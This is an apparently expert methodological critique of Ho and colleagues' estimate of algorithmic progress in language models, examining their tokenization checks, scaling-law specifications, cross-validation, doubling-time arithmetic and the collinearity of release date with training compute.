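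The 10% comes from the regression, so it already includes any drift in the scores, and the comparison cannot show that the drift is small. Later models are also larger, and the regression may attribute part of a shift in scoring to their size. It would then overestimate how much compute lowers loss, which lengthens the estimated doubling time for algorithmic progress. So even if all the drift favoured later models, the estimated doubling time would not necessarily be too short.

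### The vocabulary check

Ho and colleagues tested the effect of tokenization by adding a term to their formula, a coefficient times the logarithm of the vocabulary size. This form suits an untrained model, whose loss per token equals that logarithm. Adding the term shortened the median doubling time from 8.4 to 8.0 months in the first version of the paper and from 6.1 to 5.5 months in the conference version. The modified formula predicted held-out models about as well as the original. Ho and colleagues take this as some evidence that differences in tokenization do not substantially change the result.

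The test is weak because vocabulary size barely varies within a benchmark. On each of the three benchmarks, most models fall in the same bar of the paper's histogram of vocabulary sizes. The new term therefore has nearly the same value for most models on a benchmark (about 9.2 for Penn Treebank, 10.0 for WikiText-2 and 12.5 for WikiText-103). Because the formula already has constants that set a separate level for each benchmark, the term adds almost no information to the regression, and the doubling time would probably have stayed about the same whether or not tokenization mattered.

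Vocabulary size is also a poor measure of what distorts the scores. A vocabulary of 30,000 whole words and one of 30,000 sub-words have the same log size, but the sub-word vocabulary splits a text into more tokens and needs no unknown-word symbol. Moreover, changing the unit multiplies the loss by a factor, while the extra vocabulary-size term adds a fixed amount.

Corrections based on vocabulary can mislead even when vocabularies vary widely. In 2024, Tao and colleagues used a loss that subtracts the score of a simple model based only on how often each token occurs. They justified it by citing its 0.989 correlation with bits per character across their models. Schaeffer and Koyejo found that nearly all of this correlation came from differences in model size, since larger models do better on both measures. Among models of the same size, the correlation ranged from −0.61 to +0.48, and after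 subtracting the average for each size it was 0.057.

The check is weak because the models vary little in vocabulary, but that is also somewhat reassuring. If most models on WikiText-103 used its standard word vocabulary, few scores are not comparable with the rest. However, the exceptions probably include many of the large pretrained models, nearly all of which use sub-words. These are among the latest and highest-compute models in the data, where a few observations can have a large effect on a fitted trend.

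A stronger check would convert every score to loss per word or per byte before fitting. For a model with a public tokenizer, this only requires counting its tokens in the test text and multiplying as in the example above. Closed-vocabulary models would still need separate treatment because of their unknown words. A cruder alternative is to add an indicator for sub-word tokenization to the formula and let the regression estimate the shift. The indicator's effect would be hard to separate from those of release date and model size, though, because developers adopted sub-words around the time they began training much larger models.

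## Choosing and fitting the augmented scaling law

After collecting each model's loss, size, amount of training data and date, researchers need a formula that relates the four. A regression can only attribute a fall in loss to causes that have a term in the formula, so the estimate depends on the choice of formula as well as the data. Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the augmented scaling law by how well they predicted the loss of models left out of the fit.

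### Adding a date to the Chinchilla law

The Chinchilla law is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, the floor on L. A and B set the sizes of the parameter term and the data term, and the exponents α and β set how fast those terms shrink as N and D grow. Doubling N multiplies the parameter term by 2^(−0.3), or about 0.81, if α is 0.3, and by about 0.97 if α is 0.05.

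Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this law to models of one design. To let designs improve over time, Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with effective parameters and effective data:

N_eff = N × exp(g_N (Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × exp(g_D (Y − Y₀))

Y is the publication date in years, including fractions of a year, and Y₀ is a reference year. The growth rates g_N and g_D describe how fast better methods stretch each resource. If g_N is 0.7, a model published one year after the reference year performs as if it had e^0.7, or about twice, as many parameters. Substituting these into the Chinchilla law gives the augmented scaling law:

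L = E + (A/N^α) × exp(−α_year (Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × exp(−β_year (Y − Y₀))

Here α_year equals α times g_N, and β_year equals β times g_D. The regression estimates α_year and β_year, and dividing them by the exponents α and β gives the growth rates g_N and g_D. The same yearly fall in loss therefore implies faster progress if the exponents are smaller.

### The fitted formula

The version that Ho and colleagues chose, which they call model 7, is

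L = exp[a − α_year (Y − Y₀) − α ln(N/N₀)] + exp[b − β_year (Y − Y₀) − β ln(D/D₀)]

The formula drops the irreducible loss and replaces the constants A and B with a and b, which each take a separate value for WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank. Writing the two terms as exponentials keeps them positive. N₀ and D₀ are small reference values from the data, and dividing by them makes the formula easier to fit. Model 7 has ten coefficients: three values of a, three of b, two exponents and two date coefficients.

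A formula with only one of these terms becomes linear after taking logarithms. Whitfill keeps only the data term, which gives ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year (Y − Y₀), and fits this with ordinary linear regression. The sum of two terms does not become linear, so Ho and colleagues searched numerically for the coefficients that minimise the average squared difference between predicted and observed losses. They also tried L1 regularisation, which adds a penalty proportional to the absolute size of the coefficients and tends to set those that contribute little to exactly zero.

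### What the formula assumes

Model 7 uses the same exponents for recurrent networks and transformers. Ho and colleagues cite earlier findings that architectures scale differently, and that recurrent networks can be more efficient than transformers at small scales. If transformers gain more from each doubling of size, a shared exponent is too small for them and too large for recurrent networks. Transformers are the newer group, so the date terms will absorb part of the difference.

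*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2024) provides some support for sharing exponents across model families. It uses losses from 485 published models to estimate more than 1,000 scaling laws. Families scaled differently, but often similarly enough that the researchers could predict a model's performance from a single other model with the same architecture, using scaling parameters from other families. However, this is evidence about predicting performance. For given date coefficients, the doubling time is proportional to the exponents, so an error in the exponents that barely affects predicted loss can still change the estimated rate of progress a lot.

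In the formula, efficiency also grows at one constant rate from 2012 to 2023, for small and large models alike. Ho and colleagues tested whether the rate was constant over time by letting it change once, at the start of a year, trying each year from 2016 to 2020. The median doubling time was shorter after the change in every case, but the difference was pronounced only for 2017. They concluded that there was no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, and that their method lacked the statistical power to rule out a smaller one. The sample has few models from before 2017, so the estimate of the earlier rate is especially weak.

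They also tested for a single jump in efficiency from the transformer. A variant of model 7 multiplied the predicted loss of every transformer by a fitted factor between 0 and 1. The factor lowered loss by 4.6% (interval 3.0% to 7.0%). Because the exponents are small, this reduction is equivalent to using 7.2 times as much compute (interval 3.3 to 45.7 times). Model 7 has no term for such a jump and spreads it over the whole period as steady progress. The factor cannot exceed 1, so this variant could not have found that transformers were less efficient than the designs they replaced.

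A third assumption is that all laboratories publishing on the same date are equally efficient. Whitfill calls this "hard to believe if taken literally", since it would mean that Anthropic's algorithms in 2025 were no better than xAI's, and xAI's no better than those of academic groups. He adds a term for each model to the growth equations, and assumes that these terms average zero and are unrelated to the date. The date trend then describes the average laboratory, and the extra terms become part of the regression's error. They do not bias the estimates if a laboratory's relative efficiency is unrelated to the size of the models it trains, but Whitfill doubts that this condition holds.

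Another way to allow for such differences is to estimate efficiency separately for each family of models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) fitted a single scaling law to about 100 public models, in which families differ only in how efficiently they convert training compute into capabilities. One could then plot each family's efficiency against its release date without assuming that efficiency depends on the date alone. This method requires several model sizes per family, but Ho and colleagues' sample has at most three models from any paper. Ruan also measures capabilities with benchmarks instead of perplexity.

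### Leaving out the irreducible loss

Setting E to zero implies that loss would approach zero with enough parameters and data, which is impossible for real text. Ho and colleagues left E out because they could not estimate it precisely from their data and because including it hardly changed the doubling time.

Leaving irreducible loss out of the formula should have little effect on the estimated rate of progress. Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0 nats, of which 1.5 is irreducible. A larger training run or a better algorithm that cuts the rest by 10% cuts the total by only 5%. A formula without an irreducible term therefore makes both effects look half as large, but the ratio between them, which determines the rate of progress, stays the same. The cancellation is exact only if irreducible loss is a constant share of the total. In practice its share grows as models improve, so the largest and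 latest models will have higher losses than the trend predicts, and the regression has to attribute the difference to size, date or both.

As a check, Ho and colleagues added an irreducible loss for each benchmark and refitted the formula. The doubling time was 8.8 months (95% interval 4.2 to 18.7), compared with 8.4 months without the irreducible loss. In the conference version, the same check gave 5.4 months instead of 6.1.

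This check is weak because the fitted floors are so close to zero that the formula is almost the same as model 7, so one would expect a similar doubling time. For WikiText-103, the estimated floor was zero to three decimal places in both versions. For WikiText-2, it was −0.04 nats in the first version and −0.11 in the conference version, although a cross-entropy loss cannot be negative. A more informative check would fix the floor at a realistic positive value and refit the other coefficients.

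### Cross-validation and the rival formulas

Ho and colleagues compared formulas by leave-one-out cross-validation. For each of the 231 models, they fitted the formula to the other 230, predicted the loss of the model left out, and recorded the squared error. They then averaged the errors. Adding coefficients always improves the fit to the models used, but if the extra coefficients only capture noise, predictions for the models left out get worse.

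They did this for 15 formulas, each with six penalty strengths from 0 to 0.02, for a total of 90 specifications. They also ran a few formulas for comparison only. The table gives each formula's lowest error across the six strengths and uses their model numbers. The conference version uses the corrected data.

| Formula | First version | Conference version |
|---|---|---|
| Model 7: constants for each benchmark, progress in parameters and data | 0.0486 | 0.0468 |
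| Model 8: as 7, but progress in data only | 0.0487 | 0.0467 |
| Model 9: as 7, but progress in parameters only | 0.0493 | 0.0461 |
| Model 12: one efficiency factor multiplying both terms | 0.0490 | 0.0457 |
| Model 10: as 7, with a separate rate for each benchmark | 0.0485 | 0.0422 |
| Model 11: as 10, with separate exponents for each benchmark | 0.0510 | 0.0440 |
| Model 13: as 7, with separate exponents for transformers | 0.0501 | 0.0438 |
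| Model 15: as 7, with exponents that also change over time | 0.0486 | 0.0461 |
| Model 14: progress only through changing exponents | 0.0630 | 0.0514 |
| Model 16: no progress | 0.0631 | 0.0629 |
| Model 17: no progress, separate exponents for transformers | 0.0641 | 0.0567 |
| Model 18: total compute and date only | 0.7205 | 0.0554 |

An average squared error of 0.0486 corresponds to a typical miss of 0.22 nats, or a perplexity off by about 25%. Ho and colleagues report that model 7 accounts for about 91% of the variation in held-out losses. Models 16 and 17, which have no progress terms, had average squared errors of 0.063 to 0.067 across all six penalty strengths in the first version, a typical miss of 0.25 to 0.26 nats. Knowing the release date therefore improves prediction, but a formula that uses only size, training data and benchmark already explains most of the variation.

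In model 8, better methods only increase the effective amount of data, while in model 9 they only increase the effective number of parameters. The two models' errors are within about 1% of each other in both versions, so these data give almost no indication of which resource researchers learned to use better. Model 12 reduces both terms by the same percentage each year, which avoids having to choose between them, and it predicts about as well.

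Model 10, which lets each benchmark have its own rate of progress, had the lowest error in both versions. Ho and colleagues chose model 7 because its error was almost identical (0.0486 against 0.0485) and its single rate of progress is easier to interpret. They also say it has two fewer coefficients, though by the formulas in their appendix the difference is four. On the corrected data, the gap in error is no longer negligible. With the penalty strength they used for their main estimate, the error is 0.042 for model 10 and 0.048 for model 7, although they still describe the two as performing essentially equally well.

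If the rates differ between benchmarks, the single doubling time is an average that depends on how many models were tested on each. WikiText-2 and WikiText-103 use the same test text, so an improvement in pretraining should appear on both. Different rates on those two would suggest that the scores reflect changes in vocabulary or training text, or in which groups reported each benchmark.

Giving transformers separate exponents made predictions slightly worse in the first version but better in the conference version, where model 13 ranked second. Model 7 fell from second to eleventh of the 15 candidates between the two versions. The leading formulas have such similar errors that reanalyzing the data reordered them, which is a reason to give little weight to the ranking and more to the range of doubling times the formulas produce.

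A new design can have a steeper scaling curve as well as a better starting point, so Ho and colleagues tested exponents that change over time. They concluded that this kind of progress was negligible because model 14 predicted about as badly as the formulas without progress, and the fitted rates of change were very small, around 0.001 to 0.01.

The form of the formula makes that conclusion doubtful. Its exponent equals a constant plus a rate times log Y, where Y is the year. The natural logarithm of the year rises only from 7.607 in 2012 to 7.612 in 2023, so a rate of 0.01 changes the exponent by only 0.00005 over the whole period. Raising an exponent by 0.01 would take a rate of about 1.8, which a penalty on large coefficients discourages. On the corrected data, the error of model 14 was 0.051 without a penalty and about 0.064 with even the weakest one, as one would expect if the penalty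 stopped the exponents from changing. Measuring Y from a reference year would have been a better test of whether the exponents change over time.

### The compute-only formula

The simplest candidate uses only training compute and date. It replaces the two terms with one:

L = exp[a − α_year (Y − Y₀) − α_C ln(C/C₀)]

C is 6ND, the usual estimate of training compute, and α_C is a single exponent on compute. This formula is the most direct way to estimate how fast the compute needed for a given loss falls. It gave doubling times of roughly 1 to 5 months, much shorter than the headline estimate. Ho and colleagues called these results implausible and left the formula out of their main analysis. They argued that it misrepresents how loss scales and reported that its predictions were far worse than those of any other formula, with an error of about 0.72.

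That error is too large for the formula to explain, so the numerical search probably failed. If an error of 0.0486 leaves 9% of the variation unexplained, the held-out losses have a variance of about 0.54, which is also the error from predicting the average loss for every model. The compute-only formula can make that prediction by setting its exponent and date coefficient to zero, so with 231 models and a handful of coefficients it should not do much worse. The search evidently failed elsewhere too, since model 11 in the conference version had an error of 0.144 without a penalty and 0.046 with the weakest penalty.

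In the conference version, the error of the compute-only formula is about 0.055 at every penalty strength, which is lower than for either formula without progress terms and about 18% higher than for model 7. However, Ho and colleagues kept the first version's claim that this formula is far worse than any other. They also kept the fitted exponent of 0.004 and the doubling times of 1 to 5 months, with identical intervals. These numbers probably come from the failed fit, so the doubling time the formula gives on the corrected data is unclear.

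The main theoretical objection to the compute-only formula is that it ignores how parameters and data complement each other. Under this formula, a model with one parameter trained on 10²⁴ tokens would perform as well as one with 10¹² parameters trained on 10¹² tokens. Under the Chinchilla law, the one-parameter model would do much worse because its parameter term stays large. Ho and colleagues, who raise this objection, accept that nobody trains models this unbalanced, but point out that the ratio of tokens to parameters in their data spans more than five orders of magnitude.

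How much this objection matters depends on the exponents. Suppose two models use the same compute, but one has equal numbers of parameters and tokens while the other has a thousand times as many of one as of the other. Suppose also that both terms of the Chinchilla law have the same constant and exponent. With an exponent of 0.3, the unbalanced model's reducible loss is 59% higher. With an exponent of 0.05, close to what Ho and colleagues estimate, it is only 1.5% higher, so by their estimates imbalance alone has little effect. The compute-only formula has a more serious restriction: doubling the parameters must help exactly as much as doubling the data. This may account for its higher error.

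They also argue that the compute-only formula scales unrealistically, which pushes its exponent towards zero. They put both laws over the same denominator, (ND)^α, and say that the Chinchilla numerator rises as N or D grows while the compute-only numerator falls. But the compute-only numerator is 6^(−α), which does not depend on N or D. If N and D grow in proportion, the Chinchilla law without a floor is itself a power law in compute with an exponent of α/2, and the compute-only formula can match it exactly. An exponent of 0.05 on parameters and data should therefore appear as about 0.025 on compute. This is six times the reported 0.004, which is further evidence that the fit failed.

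Ho and colleagues still have reason to prefer model 7, which predicts better on the corrected data and lets parameters and data have different effects. But rejecting a formula partly because its doubling time is implausibly short makes the remaining estimates look more consistent than they otherwise would.

### Equal predictions from different rates of progress

Cross-validation measures how well a formula predicts the loss of a model that resembles the others in the sample, but not whether the formula correctly divides the fall in loss between release date and compute, which rose over the same period.

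In the earlier example, loss fell by 0.30 nats over two years while compute rose tenfold. A formula in which compute accounts for 0.20 nats of that drop gives a doubling time of 14 months, and one in which it accounts for only 0.10 nats gives under 4 months. Both formulas make the same predictions for models on this trend, so if most models in the sample follow it, cross-validation on those models cannot distinguish between the formulas.

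The predictions differ only for models with unusually high or low compute for their date. For a model with ten times the usual compute, they differ by 0.10 nats, less than half the typical prediction error of 0.22 nats. Such models are a minority in this example, and averaging over the whole sample further reduces the effect of their errors on the score. A formula with the wrong split could score better if it happened to capture something else, such as a change in how developers tokenize the test text. Cross-validation would be a better test of the split if researchers held out the models with unusual compute for their date and compared formulas only on those.

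## Turning the fitted coefficients into a doubling time

The regression coefficients estimate how much loss falls with each extra year and with each increase in parameters or data. Converting them into a doubling time involves dividing small, uncertain numbers by one another, so small changes in the coefficients can change the result a lot.

### The formulas

The growth rate of effective data, g_D, is β_year/β. Effective data doubles when exp(g_D × t) reaches 2, so its doubling time in years is

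T_D = ln 2 / g_D = (β/β_year) × ln 2

The same reasoning for parameters gives

T_N = ln 2 / g_N = (α/α_year) × ln 2

Training compute is about 6ND, so effective compute is 6 × N_eff × D_eff. When two exponentially growing quantities are multiplied, their growth rates add, so effective compute grows at g_N + g_D and doubles every

T_C = ln 2 / (g_N + g_D) = 1 / (1/T_N + 1/T_D)

If effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, for example, effective compute would double every 8.

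Ho and colleagues published these coefficients for model 7, their preferred formula:

| Coefficient | First version (95% interval) | Conference version (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| α_year (date, parameter term) | 0.004 (−0.058 to 0.032) | −0.001 (−0.032 to 0.017) |
| α (exponent on parameters) | 0.068 (0.045 to 0.127) | 0.083 (0.058 to 0.102) |
| β_year (date, data term) | 0.036 (−0.002 to 0.080) | 0.038 (0.017 to 0.082) |
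| β (exponent on data) | 0.040 (0.023 to 0.062) | 0.030 (0.020 to 0.050) |

In the first version, g_N is 0.004/0.068, or 0.06, and g_D is 0.036/0.040, or 0.90. They add up to 0.96 a year, which gives a doubling time of 8.7 months, compared with a published median of 8.4 months. In the conference version, g_N is −0.01 and g_D is 1.27. They add up to 1.25 a year, which gives a doubling time of 6.6 months, compared with a published median of 6.1 months.

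Almost all of the difference between the versions comes from the exponent on data, which fell from 0.040 to 0.030. The old exponent combined with the conference version's other coefficients would give a doubling time of 8.9 months.

Nearly all the measured progress is in the data term, which mixes better algorithms with better data. Taken literally, the first version implies that effective data doubled every nine months while effective parameters took almost 12 years to double, and the conference version implies that effective parameters shrank slightly. But model 9, which allows progress only in parameters, predicts about as well. α_year and β_year are also negatively correlated across refits on resampled data. In the first version, neither date coefficient is statistically distinguishable from zero, although the growth rate that combines them is.

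The split is even less credible when training data is counted as tokens seen, including repeated passes. With that definition, and leaving out models with an unknown number of epochs, the conference coefficients imply that effective data grew 49-fold a year while effective parameters shrank by 41% a year. Neither rate plausibly describes research, but together they give a doubling time of 2.5 months, close to the published median of 3.0.

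### Why the median differs from the point estimate

The published doubling times are medians over 100 refits on resampled data, whereas 8.7 and 6.6 months come from a single set of coefficients. Rounding explains part of the gap, because the coefficients are published to only three decimal places. Coefficients that round to those in the first version could give 8.4 to 9.0 months. In the conference version, rounding allows only 6.4 to 6.9 months, so it cannot account for the median of 6.1.

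The rest arises because the median of a ratio is generally not the ratio of the medians. Suppose three refits give values of 0.030, 0.036 and 0.050 for β_year and, in the same order, 0.040, 0.030 and 0.050 for β. The median coefficients are 0.036 and 0.040, which imply a growth rate of 0.90 and a doubling time of 9.2 months. But the growth rates of the three refits are 0.75, 1.20 and 1.00, and their median of 1.00 implies a doubling time of 8.3 months. The difference depends on how the errors in the two coefficients are correlated, which a table of separate coefficients does not show.

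A median is still a better summary than a mean here. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, explains that when the denominator of a ratio is noisy and close to zero, the estimated ratio can be far from the true value. If the denominator follows a normal distribution, the ratio has no mean or variance, so averaging more refits would not make the result converge.

### Small numbers in the denominator

Calculating the growth rates requires dividing by the scaling exponents, which are small. Calculating the doubling time then requires dividing by the combined growth rate, which depends on date coefficients that are close to zero. The table shows how the results change in the first version when one coefficient moves to an end of its published interval and the rest stay the same.

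| Change | Growth rate per year | Yearly efficiency gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 2.6-fold | 8.7 months |
| β = 0.023 | 1.62 | 5.1-fold | 5.1 months |
| β = 0.062 | 0.64 | 1.9-fold | 13.0 months |
| β_year = 0.080 | 2.06 | 7.8-fold | 4.0 months |
| β_year = −0.002 | 0.01 | 1.01-fold | 79 years |

Changing only the exponent on data moves the estimated doubling time from about 5 months to 13. The two exponents differ by less than 0.04, so their predicted losses differ little over a modest range of data. Doubling the data multiplies the data term by 0.984 with the lower exponent and by 0.958 with the higher one.

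The last row overstates the uncertainty, because a refit with a low β_year usually has a higher α_year, which offsets it. The rows for β may understate the uncertainty, because if less of the fall in loss is attributed to data in a refit, more may be attributed to the release date, which would lower β and raise β_year together.

The fitted exponents are also well below the values of around 0.3 that Hoffmann and colleagues found. Ho and colleagues think the range of their data may be the reason, because the Chinchilla law, an earlier OpenAI scaling law and their own formula have similar slopes over much of the compute range of most of their models. They doubt that leaving out the irreducible loss distorted the exponents, since adding it barely changed them, but that check is as weak for the exponents as it is for the doubling time.

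Substituting 0.3 for the fitted exponents would not correct the doubling time, because Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents describe the part of the loss above a floor, and model 7 has no floor. The date coefficients would also change if the exponents did.

### Matching the gain from doubled compute

The formula for T_C assumes that effective parameters and effective data are worth the same to a developer, so their growth rates can be added. Ho and colleagues therefore also calculated the doubling time numerically. They first found the split between parameters and data that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute, then did the same for twice as much compute and recorded the fall in loss. They then searched for the number of years of algorithmic progress that would produce the same fall.

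With the first version's coefficients, doubling compute in this way lowers loss by 1.7%, and a year of progress lowers it by 2.4%, so progress takes about 0.73 years, or 8.7 months, to lower loss as much as the doubling does. Over 100 refits, Ho and colleagues got a median of 8.6 months, compared with 8.4 from the formula. In the conference version, both methods gave 6.1 months.

The algebra almost guarantees this agreement. At the best split, a 1% increase in parameters lowers loss by the same amount as a 1% increase in data, since otherwise the developer could do better by shifting compute between them. A 1% increase in compute therefore lowers loss by that amount however the developer spends it. A year of progress is equivalent to increasing the logarithm of parameters by g_N and the logarithm of data by g_D, so it lowers loss by g_N + g_D times as much as a unit increase in the logarithm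 of compute. This sum is the growth rate in the formula. The two methods can differ only because a doubling is not a very small change, and with these coefficients they differ by less than 1%.

The numerical method checks the arithmetic, but it would repeat any error in the coefficients. It is useful for formulas whose exponents change over time, where the simple expression no longer applies. Neither result describes models far from the best split between model size and data. A model with too little data for its size would gain more from progress in the use of data than the formula implies.

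The same algebra gives an exponent on compute of αβ/(α + β) when compute is split optimally between parameters and data. For the first version this is 0.025, or 1/40. Ho and colleagues write that their loss falls roughly as compute to the power of 1/20, but 1/20 is about the size of the separate exponents on parameters and data.

### The 22,000-fold gain

Ho and colleagues extrapolate their doubling time from 2014 through 2023 and estimate that algorithmic progress improved performance by the same amount as about 22,000 times more compute would have. They use the median doubling time across several formulas instead of the one for model 7. The total is very sensitive to that choice because nine years contain many doublings.

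| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Gain over nine years |
|---|---|---|
| 8.4 months | First version, model 7 | 7,400-fold |
| 7.8 months | First version, several formulas | 15,000-fold |
| 7.5 months | Conference version, several formulas | 22,000-fold |
| 6.1 months | Conference version, model 7 | 210,000-fold |

The total of 22,000 matches the combined median in both the first version and the conference version. The uncertainty within a single fit is much larger than these differences. For model 7, the first version's interval for the doubling time runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, which would give gains of about 17 million-fold and 190-fold respectively.

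Ho and colleagues then compare this gain with the growth in physical compute, which they put at about a million-fold. Multiplying the two gives a 22-billion-fold increase in effective compute, and they attribute slightly under two-thirds of it to physical compute. They measure that share on a logarithmic scale, where a million-fold increase makes up 58% of the total. Their chart instead shows 17-million-fold growth in physical compute, which makes up 62%. They also cite a doubling time of six months, which would give only about 260,000-fold growth over nine years, and a share of 56%.

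No comparison in the data shows an efficiency gain of 22,000-fold, or even 10,000-fold. A 22,000-fold gain would be visible only if an early model had used 22,000 times as much compute as a later model with the same loss. If the later model took 10¹⁹ FLOP, the early one would have needed 2.2 × 10²³, well above the compute used by about 90% of the models in the sample. Ho and colleagues point out that early researchers were unlikely to train on that scale, so the absence of such pairs is not evidence against the estimate. But it does mean that the total depends entirely on the assumption that efficiency gains from different years and scales can be multiplied together.

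They give a reason to doubt this assumption, since some techniques may stop helping as models grow and others may help only large models. They say their work gives no compelling evidence that a very small model could match a much larger one by using every modern technique. The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* also suggest that gains can depend on scale, since they account for a 3,360-fold gain only when extrapolated to 2023 compute levels.

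### Shares for scaling and algorithms

Ho and colleagues also estimate how much of the improvement between particular pairs of models came from scale and how much from algorithms. They use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. They change one factor at a time from its old value to its new one, record how much predicted perplexity falls, and average each factor's contribution over every possible order of changes.

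Suppose an old model has a perplexity of 100. More scale alone would lower it to 60, better algorithms alone to 80, and both together to 48. Scale contributes 40 points if it comes first and 32 if it comes second, for an average of 36. Algorithms contribute 20 points if they come first and 12 if they come second, for an average of 16. Scale therefore accounts for 69% of the 52-point drop and algorithms for 31%.

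The published calculation has four factors: parameters, data, and the efficiency with which models use each. In the table, the share for algorithms is the sum of the two efficiency factors. The conference version leaves out parameter efficiency because it is almost always zero.

| Pair of models | Algorithms' share, first version | Algorithms' share, conference version |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 41% | 44% |
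| Recurrent network (2012) to transformer (2018) | 33% | 32% |
| Recurrent network (2012) to GPT-3 | 19% | 24% |
| LSTM (2016) to transformer (2018) | 21% | 18% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 (2019) | 5% | 5% |
| Transformer (2018) to Gopher (2021) | 13% | 13% |

Ho and colleagues summarise these results by attributing 60–95% of the gains to scaling and 5–40% to algorithms. The conference version repeats these ranges, although its table shows an algorithmic share as high as 44%. It describes the shares as illustrative because they come from a single set of coefficients without intervals.

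Model 7 assumes a constant rate of algorithmic progress, so the share for algorithms falls in the later pairs mainly because parameters and data grew faster between those models. The falling share is therefore not evidence that algorithmic progress slowed. Shapley shares also depend on the pair of models chosen, so they need not match the 58% or 62% for compute in the extrapolation.

### The transformer's contribution

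One variant of model 7 includes a fitted factor for transformers. In the paper's first version, this factor lowers loss by 4.6%, a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2-fold. In the conference version, it lowers loss by 5.4%, a gain of 9.6-fold, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 34.5.

A small fall in loss corresponds to a large efficiency gain because the exponent on compute is close to zero. If loss is proportional to compute to the power of −0.025, a model needs about 6.5 times as much compute to lower its loss by 4.6%. With an exponent of −0.05, it would need only 2.6 times as much.

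Both estimates assume a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, far larger than most in the data. At 10²² FLOP the gains are 6.6-fold and 8.4-fold, so the assumed scale matters less than the exponents. Most other formulas give similar values, but one gave a notably larger gain in the first version, and three did in the conference version.

Ho and colleagues calculate that the transformer provided about 20% of the total gain since 2014 in the first version and 23% in the conference version, or nearly two years of progress. They divide the logarithm of the transformer's gain by the logarithm of about 20,000, the total gain from formulas with no separate transformer factor. The published coefficients for the variant with that factor imply that everything else doubled efficiency every 5.7 months in the first version and every 3.4 months in the conference version. Both are faster than model 7's rate for all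 progress together, although the remaining progress should look slower once the transformer has its own factor. The share is therefore unreliable, because its numerator and denominator come from fits that give inconsistent rates for the rest of the progress.

Ho and colleagues quote a 61-fold gain for the transformer from Hernandez and Brown, who compared a 2017 transformer with a 2014 design on an English-to-French translation benchmark. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* credits Ho and colleagues with a 60-fold gain, but their regression did not produce that figure. Controlled experiments on language modelling also suggest a larger gain than the regression does.

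## Separating release date from training compute

Researchers calculate a doubling time from the ratio between the effects of release date and compute on loss. They estimate both effects from the same models, and later models generally used more compute. Ho and colleagues list this collinearity, a strong correlation between explanatory variables, among the limitations of their study, because researchers introduced better algorithms during the same years in which they scaled up training.

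### What the trend in compute leaves open

The problem is easiest to see in a simplified formula with one term for compute and one for date:

ln L = a − β ln C − b·Y

Here β is the scaling exponent on compute, and b, the date coefficient, is the yearly fall in log loss at a fixed amount of compute. As in the earlier formulas, efficiency grows at a rate of b/β, and its doubling time in years is ln 2 divided by that rate.

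Suppose every developer trained on a trend line along which compute grows at rate g, so that ln C = c + gY. Substituting this into the formula gives

ln L = (a − βc) − (b + βg)Y

Loss then falls at a single yearly rate, s = b + βg. Every pair of values for b and β with the same s predicts the same losses, so the models determine s but neither b nor β. Rearranging gives

b/β = s/β − g

The first term, s/β, is the growth rate of effective compute from all causes. Subtracting the growth rate of physical compute gives the part due to algorithms, but this requires a value for β.

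The table is illustrative. It assumes that log loss falls by 0.10 a year along the trend and that compute grows 4.1-fold a year, so g = ln 4.1 = 1.41. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites the growth figure as an estimate for notable models.

| Exponent β | Date coefficient b | Yearly efficiency gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.029 | 1.8-fold | 14 months |
| 0.04 | 0.044 | 3.0-fold | 7.6 months |
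| 0.03 | 0.058 | 6.8-fold | 4.3 months |

With an exponent of 0.071, compute alone would explain the whole fall in loss, and with a larger exponent the formula would imply that algorithms got worse. The same algebra applies to regressions that replace loss with a capability score, such as the one in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

Real models do not all lie on the trend line. If d is the amount by which a model's ln C exceeds the trend for its date, the formula becomes

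ln L = (a − βc) − sY − βd

The regression estimates s from how loss falls over time across the whole sample. It estimates β only from d, or whether models with unusually high compute for their release date had unusually low loss. Adding a thousand models whose compute is on the trend line would make the estimate of s more precise, but not the estimate of β.

### The same problem in demography

Demographers face an exact version of this problem when they try to separate the effects of age, calendar year and year of birth on mortality, for example. Age always equals calendar year minus year of birth, so none of the three can vary while the other two stay fixed. If the three effects are linear, infinitely many combinations of slopes fit equally well, and a larger survey does not help. Researchers can estimate certain sums, such as the slope for age plus the slope for calendar year, but they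 need an assumption from outside the data to separate the slopes.

Compute and release date are only approximately related, since developers train both small and large models in the same year. β is therefore identified in the simplified formula, meaning that enough models off the trend line would determine it.

Demographers can also estimate bends in a trend, because straight lines in the other two variables cannot reproduce a bend. The equivalent here would be a period when compute grew unusually fast. Loss should also fall faster in that period, and the larger β is, the greater the speedup should be. Ho and colleagues describe a sharp increase in compute around 2018 and 2019, followed by a return to earlier growth rates. But developers were also adopting transformers, sub-word tokens and pretraining on web text around that time. All of these lower the measured loss, so the bend does not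 isolate the effect of compute.

### How much precision the correlation costs

Statisticians measure the cost of collinearity with the variance inflation factor. In a regression with two explanatory variables whose correlation is r, the variance of each estimated coefficient is larger than it would be without the correlation by a factor of

1/(1 − r²)

The standard error grows by the square root of this factor. The last column of the table shows how many models would estimate β as precisely as 231 models with correlated date and compute, if date and compute were uncorrelated but the data were otherwise similar.

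| Correlation r | Variance inflation | Standard error | Equivalent number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 times larger | 173 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 times larger | 118 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 2.3 times larger | 44 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 3.2 times larger | 23 |

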